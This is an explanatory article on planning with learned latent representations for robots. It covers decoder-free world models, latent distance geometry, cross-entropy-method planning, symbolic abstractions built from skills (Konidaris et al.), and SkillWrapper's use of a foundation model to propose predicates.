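# Planning in Learned Latent Spaces Without Reconstructing Observations

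## What makes a representation usable for planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where they lead. A chess program can do this exactly because the rules fix what every move does to the board. A robot with a camera receives images, each a grid of thousands of colour values, and has no rules for how those values change when its arm moves two centimetres to the left. One family of machine-learning methods therefore learns a compressed description of each image and how actions change that description. These methods then use the descriptions to search for actions that reach the goal, without generating the images the robot would see along the way.

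*Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "plannable representations". Here, a representation is plannable for a given planner if that planner, run only on the encoded states, finds plans that work in the real environment. The definition includes the planner because an encoding that works with one search procedure can fail with another.

### Encoder, forward model, goal and planner

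Suppose someone wants a robot arm to move a block to the far corner of a table, and shows the robot a photograph of the same table with the block already there. The photograph is a *goal image*. What the robot senses at one moment, here a camera image, is an *observation*.

An *encoder* $E$ maps an observation $o_t$ to a *latent state* $z_t = E(o_t)$, usually a short vector. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers; the encoder in *LeWorldModel* by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) returns 192. A *forward model* $f$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$. Feed it its own output and it predicts two steps ahead, then three, with no image in between. The goal photograph goes through the same encoder and becomes $z_g = E(o_g)$. The *planner* then looks for the $H$ actions whose predicted end point $\hat z_H$ lies nearest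 to the goal, typically by minimising

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 .$$

A planner that samples action sequences ranks them by a single distance between latent states, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out. If that distance is wrong, the plan is wrong, however well the forward model predicts. The planner relies on the *latent geometry*, which consists of the distances, directions and neighbourhoods among latent states.

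Comparing the predicted image with the photograph pixel by pixel, without an encoder, gives a measure that Srinivas and colleagues call both uninformative and overconstrained. Sliding the block halfway to its corner barely changes the pixel difference, because the block still doesn't overlap its goal position. The difference does increase sharply when someone switches on a lamp, even though nothing relevant has changed.

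### The case against reconstructing images

The obvious way to train an encoder is to pair it with a *decoder*, which learns to turn a latent state back into an observation, and to train both to reduce errors in the reconstructed image. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained their PlaNet system this way in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, then planned using only latent states and predicted rewards. Its successor Dreamer, from *Dream to Control* by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), also learns its latent states by reconstruction, but uses predicted latent trajectories to train a policy, a function that picks an action for each state.

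In both systems, the decoder provides a training signal for the encoder, but the agent doesn't use it when acting. A method that needs less computation might therefore train the encoder better. Two objections to reconstruction support this idea.

Reconstructing observations can waste a model's capacity. The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so, as *DreamerPro* (2021) observes of Dreamer, most of the capacity goes to whatever covers the most area, often the background. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (Havens, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze containing a television, where a model that must predict the whole scene has to learn the television programme too. In the paper's experiments, an agent earned reward for swinging up one pendulum while up to fourteen others moved at random beside it. The latent state held three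 numbers, exactly enough to describe one pendulum. A model trained to predict the full state stopped tracking the reward almost as soon as extra pendulums were added, while a model trained only to predict reward kept tracking it until there were many more. The observations were angles and velocities, not images, and the three-number limit made the full-state model almost certain to fail, but the limit did reproduce the shortage of capacity that makes reconstruction a problem.

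The other complaint about reconstruction is that small objects disappear. A ball three pixels across covers about 0.2% of a 64-by-64 image, so a decoder that leaves it out barely increases its reconstruction error. *Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) calls this "object vanishing" and shows that Dreamer's reconstructions lose or misplace objects the task depends on. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces control tasks designed to provoke the failure, with a ball shrunk to a twelfth of its usual size and a target to a third. Its decoder-free version of Dreamer beat the baselines by a wide margin on these tasks. On the ordinary versions it was only competitive, but it trained faster, taking 4.4 hours per million steps against 7.0 for the paper's own reimplementation of Dreamer. Some of the baselines it beat also had no decoder, but relied on randomly shifted copies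 of the images. Adding such shifts to the *R2-Dreamer* method made it worse on the tiny objects too, so small objects can be lost even without a decoder.

Critics of reconstruction sometimes understate its benefits. When Hafner and colleagues compared training signals for Dreamer, pixel reconstruction performed best on most tasks. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell true pairs from random ones, solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not enough. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) also finds that reconstruction can help when rewards are rare, but that it can prevent learning altogether when the scene is full of distractions.

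Removing the decoder does not remove visual distractions from the representation either. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), a plain decoder-free model reached 72.2% success at pushing a T-shaped block to a target when the scene had a single visual appearance. With 24 different appearances, success fell to 9.1%. The paper's modified model still reached 77.2%, so the necessary information could be learned, but the training had to be designed to encourage it.

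### What goes missing with the decoder

A decoder also prevents *collapse*, in which the encoder returns the same vector $c$ for every image. If the only training signal is the error between predicted and actual next latent states, $\|f(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2$, a collapsed encoder and a forward model that always predicts $c$ achieve zero error. Planning then fails because the goal also encodes to $c$, so every plan appears to reach the goal exactly. Training with a decoder prevents this because the decoder can't reconstruct two different scenes from the same vector. Without a decoder, something else has to keep the latent states apart, such as the regulariser that Maes and colleagues add to their joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts encodings instead of images.

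A second drawback of dropping reconstruction is that engineers can't view the model's predictions directly. When a PlaNet-style model goes wrong, they can decode its predictions into images, but a latent vector with no decoder is a list of numbers. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) had to train decoders alongside models for five games to interpret the hidden states. Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder after training, purely for inspection, and found that imagined sequences of a robot moving a cube kept the overall scene but blurred details such as the angle of the gripper. That kind of check takes little work and doesn't affect the planner, so the lack of a built-in decoder is more an inconvenience than a reason to train with reconstruction.

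### Latent models tied to a reward

Some of the best-known planners without decoders learn from reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which trains its hidden state to predict the reward, the value of the position and the move to play. The hidden state need not resemble the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, which does something similar for simulated robots. It models only the elements of the environment that help predict reward, and a further loss keeps successive latent states consistent.

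This solves the television problem, but it defines relevance by a single reward. If that reward concerned the block, the encoder was not trained to represent the cup beside it, so the latent state may lack the information needed to move the cup later. Most approaches that plan toward goals avoid this by training without any task reward and accepting a new goal, often a photograph, at run time. These *goal-conditioned* models take the desired end state as an input, so one model serves many goals. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared methods trained on recorded data without rewards and found that planning with a latent forward model generalised best to new layouts and tasks, but ran about 100 times slower than methods that learn a policy directly.

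### Three kinds of planner

**Graph or symbolic search** treats latent states as nodes in a graph and links two of them when the agent can get from one to the other in a short move. A standard algorithm such as Dijkstra's then finds the shortest path. In the symbolic version, the nodes are statements such as "the block is in the corner", which a robot can build from its own skills (called *options*). Only short distances need to be accurate. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) argues for adding up short hops because straight-line latent distance orders nearby states correctly but is misleading over longer ranges. The method's weakness is false links, since a single link that passes through a wall can spoil every route that uses it.

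**Gradient descent on actions** requires a differentiable forward model, which a neural network provides. The planner starts from a random plan, rolls it forward, computes how the final cost $C$ changes with each action, and adjusts all the actions to reduce it: $a \leftarrow a - \alpha \nabla_a C$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Srinivas and colleagues plan this way. The method follows the local slope of the cost, so it stops at a local minimum even if that is not the goal.

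**Sampling** methods don't need gradients. The usual choice is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). In PlaNet's version, the planner draws many candidate action sequences from a Gaussian centred on zero, runs each through the forward model and scores the outcome. It then refits the Gaussian to the best few candidates (the elites) and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the Gaussian's mean. Havens and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences of 12 actions at a time and kept 100. The 2026 experiments in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* used 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined futures per plan, which would be wasteful to render as video just to choose one push.

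CEM usually runs inside *model-predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, executes only the first part, and then replans from a new observation. Prediction errors accumulate along an imagined sequence, and the new observation corrects them. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the same loop with a very different encoder, whose latent state consists of 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each. That is 327,680 numbers, far more than a small image contains. A latent state can therefore be large, as long as it has distances that a planner can use.

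Accurate prediction does not guarantee such distances. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares features from DINO, an image encoder trained without reconstruction, with features from MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. The DINO-based model planned substantially better, even though its prediction loss was roughly a hundred times larger. Losses measured in two different latent spaces are hard to compare, so the difference in planning success is more informative than the size of the gap in loss. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues more generally that a latent state can support good forecasts without organising states by what the agent can reach.

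### A wall with one door

A small example shows what "reach" adds. Two points face each other across a long wall, each 0.5 units from it. The only door is 4 units along. The straight-line distance between the points is 1. Anything that has to walk must go to the door and back down the other side, and each leg is the long side of a right triangle:

$$2\sqrt{0.5^2 + 4^2} = 2\sqrt{16.25} \approx 8.06 .$$

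Suppose CEM plans from one point to the other in steps of one unit, with straight-line distance to the goal as its cost. Pressing against the wall brings the agent to within 0.5 of the goal, while going to the door puts it about 4.03 away, at a higher cost. The correct route has a lower cost than pressing against the wall only if the plan is long enough to pass through the door and come within 0.5 of the goal on the far side, which takes more than 7.56 units. With a horizon of seven steps or fewer, the planner therefore sends the agent to the wall and keeps it there each time it replans, even if the forward model is perfect. An encoder that placed the two points about 8 apart would fix this.

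If the door becomes one-way, the trip out is still 8.06 units long, but the trip back is impossible. If a second door 8 units along opens only in the return direction, the trip back is $2\sqrt{64.25} \approx 16.03$ units long. No arrangement of points in ordinary space can represent this difference, because the distance from $z_1$ to $z_2$ always equals the distance from $z_2$ to $z_1$. Representing it requires a *quasimetric*, a distance that may differ between going and returning.

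*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether trained encoders represent the dividing wall in TwoRoom, a simulated environment with two rooms joined by a door. It matches pairs of states by true spatial distance and compares pairs on opposite sides of the wall with pairs on the same side. Measured by squared latent distance, the opposite-side pairs were 4% closer together; measured by an added component trained to estimate travel time, they were 24% farther apart. Planning with that component reached 98.0% of distant goals, against 26.0% with latent distance. Failing to account for the wall cannot explain the whole gap, because a cost function based on decoded position, which also ignores the wall, reached 88.0%. In contrast, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a separate reproduction of LeWorldModel in the same environment, found that states across the wall lay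 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as equally distant states in one room. That figure comes from a single saved copy of the model, and the paper bases no claim about behaviour on it. Together, the two results suggest that the training recipe does not determine whether a latent space represents the wall, so this has to be measured.

### Four questions for any latent planner

Methods differ in the training data they need. Some learn from aimless movement, others require expert demonstrations, and some need action labels. The data must also cover the routes the planner will use. If no recorded trajectory passes through a door, the model has no evidence that the door can be used.

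A user can give the planner a goal as a photograph or a symbol. A photograph is convenient but specifies too much, including the position of the robot's arm. A symbol such as "block in corner" specifies only where the block should be, but the system must first learn the symbol.

Whether a representation is usable for planning depends partly on the planner. Graph search, gradient descent and the cross-entropy method (CEM) fail in different ways, so a success rate measures the encoder and planner together.

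Planning methods differ in what they require of the latent geometry. Graph search requires that neighbouring states in latent space be only a few steps apart in the environment. Gradient descent requires a cost that decreases all the way along a feasible route. CEM can get past a rise in the cost, but only if its planning horizon extends beyond the rise.

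## Symbols and abstract models built from a robot's skills

A robot that already has reliable skills can plan without measuring distances between latent states, because it only needs to know which skills it can run after which others. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, work out what a representation must contain to determine this, then build that representation from the skills themselves, so no engineer has to choose the symbols.

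Their opening example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. This is easy in a small grid world, but a larger grid has more states to search, and a real robot's states are long vectors of sensor readings. If the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and turning it, those skills handle most of the detail. Planning in all three worlds then requires only four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

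### Options, symbols and images

An *option* $o$ is a skill that runs for several time steps. Its initiation set $I_o$ contains the states in which the robot can start it. Its policy $\pi_o$ determines the motor commands while it runs, and its termination condition $\beta_o(s)$ gives the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. The robot can check whether an option is available in its current state, but it doesn't know in advance the full initiation set or where the option leads. It has to learn both by running the option.

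A *symbol* is a name for a set of states, together with a test for membership. For example, `AtTable` names the set of states in which the robot is close enough to a certain table to count as being at it. Logical operations on symbols are set operations, so "and" is intersection and "not" is complement. In the terms used for other latent planners, the encoder is the collection of these tests, and the latent state is the list of symbols that are true.

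The *image* of a set of states $X$ under an option $o$ is the set of all states in which the robot might end up if it starts somewhere in $X$ and runs $o$:

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\{s' \mid P(s'\mid s,o)>0 \text{ for some } s\in X\}.$$

Goals need no separate treatment because Konidaris and colleagues model a goal as one more option, which does nothing and can start only in a goal state. A plan reaches the goal if the robot can run every option in it, ending with the goal option.

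### Testing a plan with sets

A plan $o_1,\dots,o_n$ is *feasible* from a set $Z_0$ if a robot starting anywhere in $Z_0$ can begin each option in turn, whatever the outcomes of the earlier ones.

1. If every state in $Z_0$ belongs to $I_{o_1}$, the robot can certainly start $o_1$. If even one state doesn't, the robot might be in that state. So the first step is safe exactly when $Z_0\subseteq I_{o_1}$.
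2. After $o_1$ the robot is somewhere in $Z_1=\mathrm{Im}(Z_0,o_1)$. By definition this set holds every state the robot could have reached, and no others. By the argument of step 1, $o_2$ is safe exactly when $Z_1\subseteq I_{o_2}$.
3. Repeating this to the end of the plan gives

$$\text{the plan is feasible} \iff Z_{i-1}\subseteq I_{o_i}\ \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,n, \qquad Z_i=\mathrm{Im}(Z_{i-1},o_i).$$

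A representation that can express each option's initiation set (its *precondition*) and compute images can therefore judge any plan of any length.

A representation with less information can give the wrong answer about a plan. Suppose it describes two start sets identically, but one lies inside $I_{o_1}$ and the other lies partly outside it. It must then give the same answer for both sets about whether the one-step plan $o_1$ can be executed, and one of those answers is wrong. Konidaris and colleagues conclude that preconditions and the image operator are necessary as well as sufficient. The strict requirement is slightly weaker, because the representation can approximate an image as long as this never changes whether the image lies inside a precondition set. The rest of their construction depends on allowing such approximations.

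This slack is needed because exact images can be infeasible to compute. If an option sends every start state to its own arbitrary end state, its image has no compact description, and the robot could only store an endless list of pairs. Many robot skills are more regular. For example, a feedback controller that moves a gripper to a handle ends near the handle wherever it began. For such an option, let $\mathrm{Effect}(o)$ be the set of states in which it might end, starting from anywhere in $I_o$. Konidaris and colleagues give two conditions under which this fixed set can be used in place of every image.

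The **strong subgoal condition** holds when the start makes no difference to the set of possible outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\mathrm{Effect}(o)\quad\text{for every start set } X\subseteq I_o .$$

The **weak subgoal condition** lets the start matter, provided that it never affects which options can follow:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(o)\subseteq I_{o'} \iff \mathrm{Im}(X,o)\subseteq I_{o'}\quad\text{for every } X\subseteq I_o \text{ and every option } o'.$$

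A skill that moves a hand to a button violates the strong condition if the hand stops slightly left or right of the button depending on where it started, but it satisfies the weak one if the hand can press the button from either position. "Walk through the door you are facing" violates both, since different doors lead to different rooms. If there are only a few doors, splitting the skill into one option per door fixes this.

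When every option meets at least the weak condition, the representation reduces to a *plan graph*. Each option is a node, and an edge runs from $o_i$ to $o_j$ only when $\mathrm{Effect}(o_i)$ lies wholly inside $I_{o_j}$. Building the graph for $n$ options takes on the order of $n^2$ inclusion tests. The robot can then discard the tests and search only the graph.

### A corridor with four options

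Take a robot in a corridor ten metres long, with a sliding door at the six-metre mark. From the near side the door opens only if the robot stands between 4.8 and 5.8 metres along. From the far side it opens for anything that approaches. The robot has four skills:

| Option | Can start at (m) | Ends at (m) | Options that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | Return, Creep, Dash |
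| Creep | 0 to 3 | 5.0 to 5.4 | Return, Enter |
| Dash | 0 to 3 | 4.6 to 5.6 | Return |
| Enter | 4.8 to 5.8 | 8 to 9 | Return |

The robot can get from the start of the corridor to the far side by running Creep and then Enter, because Creep ends between 5.0 and 5.4 metres, which is inside Enter's initiation set of 4.8 to 5.8 metres. Dash also tends to finish in front of the door, and 80 of the 100 centimetres in its range of end points overlap Enter's initiation set. This partial overlap isn't enough for the graph to have an edge from Dash to Enter, because a dash may stop at 4.7 metres, where the door stays shut.

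Suppose that dashes begun in the first half metre always stop between 4.9 and 5.6 metres. Dash followed by Enter is then safe from there, but the graph omits this plan because it records only Dash's full range. Dash violates the weak subgoal condition. Splitting it by starting position gives the version that starts in the first half metre its own node, with an edge to Enter.

A plan graph uses set inclusion instead of distance, so it avoids the problem of the earlier planner, which minimised straight-line distance and got stuck against a wall because the far side looked close. Positions 4.7 and 4.8 are only ten centimetres apart, but one of them is useless for getting through the door. The graph can also represent one-way passages, because an edge in one direction doesn't imply an edge back. However, the robot can only guarantee to reach a goal that contains the whole effect set of some option.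 With these four skills, it can't guarantee to stop between 8.4 and 8.6 metres, because Enter may leave it anywhere from 8 to 9.

### Skills that change only part of the world

The plan graph works only if each skill determines the entire state. That suits a robot driving around an empty building, but not one that picks up a bottle, because picking up the bottle leaves the cupboard door as it was. Konidaris and colleagues model such skills as *abstract subgoal options*, each of which changes only the state variables listed in its *mask*.

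Computing an image then takes two operations. *Projecting* the masked variables out of a set removes every restriction on them. Intersecting the result with the effect set puts the new restrictions in:

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\mathrm{Effect}(o)\cap\mathrm{Project}(X,\mathrm{mask}(o)).$$

If $X$ is "cupboard closed and gripper on the left" and the option moves the gripper to the right, projection leaves "cupboard closed", and intersection gives "cupboard closed and gripper on the right".

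Next, the method groups the variables into *factors*, with two variables in the same factor if exactly the same options change them. In one illustration in the paper, seven variables and three options with overlapping masks give five factors. If an effect set splits into one condition per factor, one symbol per condition is enough. Otherwise, the method needs a separate symbol for each combination of factors that later options might overwrite, and the number of symbols can grow exponentially.

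The output is a file in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which most general-purpose planners can read. Each action lists the symbols that must be true beforehand and those it makes true or false. Under the strong condition, a symbolic plan predicts exactly the set of states the robot could reach. Under the weak condition, the predicted set may be wrong, but the model can still always be used to determine correctly whether a plan is feasible.

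Konidaris and colleagues first applied this to the *continuous playroom*, a simulated room where an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker over a light switch, a bell, a ball and two buttons. The hardest goal is to make a monkey cry out, which happens if the agent throws the ball at the bell while the music is on and the lights are off. The agent can only start the music with the lights on. The agent has 20 options, and the method reduced the state's 33 continuous features to 6 factors and 20 symbols. For example, pressing the green button requires three symbols to hold, which turned out to mean that the hand and the eye are both over the button and the light is on.

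FF, an off-the-shelf planner, found the 13-step plan for the monkey in 2.77 milliseconds. A breadth-first search that worked directly on the sets, without symbols, took 3.15 seconds. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that some of this thousandfold gap comes from FF's better search strategy. The plan is guaranteed to work for every random arrangement of the room, and they know of no sampling-based planner that offers this guarantee for such problems.

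The tests in this experiment were written by hand, though. When the agent learned them from 5,000 examples instead, exact inclusion proved too brittle. A movement option stops within 0.05 units of its target, and pressing a button works within 0.05 units, so the two sets share a boundary. One learned test for the green button put that boundary at about 0.046. That error of 0.004 breaks the inclusion, so the planner rejects a plan that works every time.

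### From sets to probabilities

The repair is to let symbols name probability distributions. A start set becomes a distribution $Z_0$ over states, and an initiation set becomes a classifier that returns the probability that the option can start in a given state. The image becomes the distribution over end states, given that the option did start. Each inclusion test turns into a probability, and the chance of completing a plan is their product:

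$$P(\text{plan succeeds})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\int P(s\in I_{o_j})\,Z_{j-1}(s)\,ds .$$

If Dash stops at a uniformly random point in its range, the plan Dash followed by Enter has a probability of 0.8, whereas the set version rejected it. The strong subgoal condition becomes $P(s'\mid s,o)=P(s'\mid o)$, which means that the end state is independent of the start state given the option. This is stricter than the set version because the distributions have to match, not only the sets of possible outcomes.

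Using probabilities makes small errors in a test less harmful, but it doesn't make the skills themselves more reliable. A plan of 42 steps, each 95% likely to succeed, works about 12% of the time.

The *Treasure Game* is a platform game in which an agent must work two handles, fetch a key, unlock a door and carry treasure back to the start. The shortest solution takes 42 steps. The state consists of nine numbers, such as positions and handle angles, not the screen's pixels. The agent had nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left. It ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times and split the nine skills into 39 by clustering their outcomes. From these it built 30 symbols over 7 factors and 345 action rules. It planned the full solution, which takes roughly 3,800 low-level moves to execute, in 181 milliseconds.

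Some of the rules the agent learned accurately captured probabilities that set-based symbols couldn't express. One jump reaches the ledge 53% of the time and otherwise drops the agent to the floor. Other rules were wrong but harmless. The agent had seen only one open space at the top of the screen, which held a ladder, and concluded that it could climb down from any position that high, including positions filled with concrete.

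The last experiment used a real two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a light switch. The switch controls a lamp inside the cupboard that is bright enough to stop the robot's camera from seeing what is in there. The open cupboard door blocks the switch, and the robot can't open either container while holding the bottle. Without being given any of these facts, the robot learned twelve operators for its ten skills from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. It learned two extra operators because picking up and putting down the bottle have different requirements at the cooler and at the cupboard.

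To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp, opened the door, and then went back for the bottle. The planner found this plan in 5 milliseconds and the plan for the reverse task in 4 milliseconds, while aligning the depth images sometimes took 45 seconds. The paper presents these two runs but no success rate over repeated trials. Konidaris and colleagues call it a very limited demonstration, in an environment they engineered to be simple.

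The robot's inputs also involved reconstruction. Konidaris and colleagues converted the depth images into three-dimensional grids and compressed these to 15 numbers with sparse principal component analysis, which they found could rebuild the grids with little error. Adding the robot's position, its heading and 12 joint angles gave a state of 30 numbers. The planner never turns a symbol back into an image, but the compression did cause mistakes, which cluster around the light switch. The learned operators include a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips the switch, and the paper traces this error to a compression artefact in a single recording. This looks like the small-object problem that critics of decoders describe, since a switch occupies very few cells of a grid that covers a whole cupboard.

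### Continuous abstract states

Some useful skills never satisfy a subgoal condition because their outcome depends on where they start. "Move one metre north", for example, ends one metre north of wherever it began, so splitting it would take a separate piece for each starting point. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, keep the options but represent the abstract state as a continuous vector $z=\phi(s)$.

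They call the encoder $\phi$ *dynamics-preserving* if, for every option $o$ and every reachable state $s$,

$$T(s'\mid s,o)=T(s'\mid\phi(s),o)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(I_o=1\mid s)=\Pr(I_o=1\mid\phi(s)).$$

Here $T$ is the distribution over the states in which an option ends. The two equations mean that once the agent knows $\phi(s)$, seeing the full state would not improve its prediction of where an option leads or whether the option can start. These two predictions play the same roles as the image and the precondition, respectively. Neither equation includes a task reward, so the same encoder can be used for many goals.

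Their main theorem gives the condition under which simulation in the abstract model is accurate. An agent can simulate a sequence of options in the model and translate each abstract state back into a distribution over real states, called its *grounding*. The resulting distribution over sequences of real states matches the true one if and only if $\phi$ is dynamics-preserving. To prove that this condition is sufficient, they construct the abstract model from $\phi$ and check that the distributions agree. The condition is also necessary, because if $\phi$ merges two states from which the same option leads to different places, the model makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong about at least one. The grounding is needed only for the proof, and the agent never has to generate an observation from it.

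A corollary connects this to the earlier symbols. A *finite* set of abstract states can be dynamics-preserving exactly when the strong subgoal property $P(s'\mid s,o)=P(s'\mid o)$ holds. If it holds, an option's outcome does not depend on the start state, so the abstract state only has to record which options are available. With $|\mathcal O|$ options there are at most $2^{|\mathcal O|}$ combinations. The corridor robot has four options and so at most 16 combinations, of which only three occur: Return, Creep and Dash; Return and Enter; and Return alone.

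The "only if" half of the corollary does not necessarily hold for the robot's original options, though the corollary's statement does not make this clear. For example, a robot that walks through whichever of two doors it faces has a valid finite model, although its one skill violates the strong subgoal property. The proof handles such cases by splitting each option into one version per abstract state, and shows that the split versions have the property.

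Learned encoders are never exact, so Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris also bound the damage. Suppose that, for every option and every state, the predicted transitions are off by at most $\delta_T$ and the predicted rewards by at most $\delta_R$. Then, for any policy, the expected discounted reward that the agent computes in the abstract model differs from the true figure by at most

$$\frac{\delta_R+\gamma\,\delta_T\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

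where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.995$, the setting for the baseline agent in one of their experiments, perfect rewards and a transition error $\delta_T$ of just 0.01, it allows a difference of $0.995\times0.01/0.005=1.99$ times $V_{\max}$, which rules out next to nothing. Part of the slack comes from the proof, which discounts each option as if it lasted one time step. The bound also requires a small error everywhere, whereas training reduces the average error over whatever data the agent has collected. It shows that a better model gives better plans in the limit, but it can't certify a particular trained model.

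The training objective follows from the definition. It maximises the information that the abstract state carries about the option's outcome and about which options are available:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathrm{MI}(S';\phi(S),O)+\mathrm{MI}(I;\phi(S)),$$

where MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the availability term, an ordinary classifier is enough. For the outcome term, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE and apply it to two kinds of pair. Matching the next latent state with the previous latent state and option makes the latent dynamics predictable. Matching the next latent state with the next observation prevents collapse, because a collapsed encoder couldn't tell the true pair from the random ones. No decoder is involved.

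To set a goal, the agent encodes a set of goal states and adds a reward for reaching them. It then uses Double DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy on imagined sequences of options in the abstract model, rather than searching for a plan. The agent tries the policy in the real environment and uses the new data to improve its estimate of the goal reward.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris tested this on two navigation problems. In *Pinball*, the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and in this test it saw only a top-down image. Its options were hand-written controllers that move the ball a short fixed distance along one axis. Averaged over 8 goals with 5 random seeds each, the agent that planned in the abstract model succeeded about as often as the same algorithm learning directly in the environment with the same options. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris present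 this as a gain in sample efficiency, since one pretrained model serves all the goals. For someone with only one goal, the pretraining counts against this gain.

The Pinball encoder is more persuasive evidence than the learning curves. It kept the ball's position and discarded most of the information about its velocity. Velocity matters a great deal for controlling the ball directly, but the controllers already handle it, so a planner that chooses among them can ignore it.

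*Antmaze* puts a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The observation is a vector of 29 numbers, mostly about the robot's joints, and eight learned options walk it a short distance in each compass direction. The encoder again kept what the options do not fix, which here is the position in the maze and the orientation of the torso, and dropped the joints. Over 9 goals and 5 seeds, the abstract model learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, successors of Dreamer that still train their latent states by reconstruction. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

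The Dreamer agents also use different learning algorithms and didn't start from a model pretrained around the robot's skills, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing decoder. The input is also only 29 numbers, with no background scenery to waste capacity on, so the usual objections to reconstructing images hardly apply. The result is better evidence for building a model around skills than for any particular way of training the encoder.

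### Predicates proposed by a foundation model

People can read symbols and classical planners can search them, which is not true of continuous vectors. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) returns to symbols and uses a foundation model, GPT-5, to invent them from camera images. Each *predicate* is an English phrase with slots for objects, such as "the robot is holding the cup". To check whether a predicate is true, the system shows GPT-5 the image and asks.

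SkillWrapper starts with no predicates at all. It has the robot try out sequences of skills and records which attempts succeed. It asks for a new predicate in two situations:

- One attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, yet the current model predicts success for both. The preconditions must be missing something.
- A successful attempt and a failed one produced the same change in the predicates. The vocabulary can't express what the skill achieves.

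In either case, the system gives GPT-5 the contrasting pair, and GPT-5 proposes a predicate to tell them apart. The system keeps the predicate only if it helps explain enough of the attempts so far. It then groups the successful attempts by their effects and uses whatever was true at the start of every attempt in a group as that group's preconditions.

Yang and colleagues call a model *correct* if, for every skill, it identifies exactly which states the skill succeeds from and which states count as success. A model is *sound* if every symbolic plan correctly predicts what happens when the robot runs it, and *complete* if every sequence of skills that would work has a matching symbolic plan. They prove that a correct model is sound and complete, excluding plans that pass through states where two versions of a skill apply and predict different effects.

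Once SkillWrapper has dealt with every contrasting pair, its model is consistent with all the attempts it has recorded, but it may still be incorrect. Yang and colleagues also prove that the average error tends to zero as the robot collects more episodes, assuming that GPT-5 labels every predicate correctly and that the set of candidate models is finite. That set can still be enormous. With five two-place predicates and five objects, the analysis allows up to $3^{125}$ operators per skill, or about $4\times10^{59}$, and the amount of data the proof requires grows with that number. The theorem supports the method only in the limit, so experiments are needed to show whether it is useful in practice.

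In Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, Yang and colleagues set 20 easy problems (up to 7 steps), 20 hard ones (up to 15 steps) and 10 impossible ones, which a planner should recognise as impossible. The figures are percentages of problems handled correctly, averaged over independent runs:

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
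| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without its rules for choosing what to try | 76.0 | 24.0 | 80 |
| Simulator's own predicates, learned operators | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42 |
| Foundation model picks each next action (ViLa) | 46.0 | 13.9 | 20 |
| Foundation model invents predicates in batches | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |

The comparison with batch invention is the most informative because both systems use the same foundation model, data collection and operator learning, and differ only in when and how they request predicates. Requesting them only when the learned model has failed to explain something raised the score on easy problems from 23.3% to 74.0%. SkillWrapper also beat the simulator's own predicates on the hard problems, even though those predicates describe every state unambiguously, so a complete description of the world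 isn't necessarily a good one for planning.

The last column is best read alongside the other two, because random exploration scores 100 on impossible problems only because its model finds almost no plans for any problem. SkillWrapper's 100 is more meaningful, since SkillWrapper also solves most of the easy problems.

SkillWrapper's learned model was less sound outside simulation. Yang and colleagues trained it on a tabletop robot arm in three small environments, then tested it in a larger one with all five objects. It recognised only 66.7% of the impossible problems, and for the rest it allowed plans to goals that could not be reached. The expert's operators recognised only 46.7%. On another robot, with two arms, six skills and several ways to get irreversibly stuck, SkillWrapper was outperforming all the baselines within five rounds of data collection.

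### Where the skills come from

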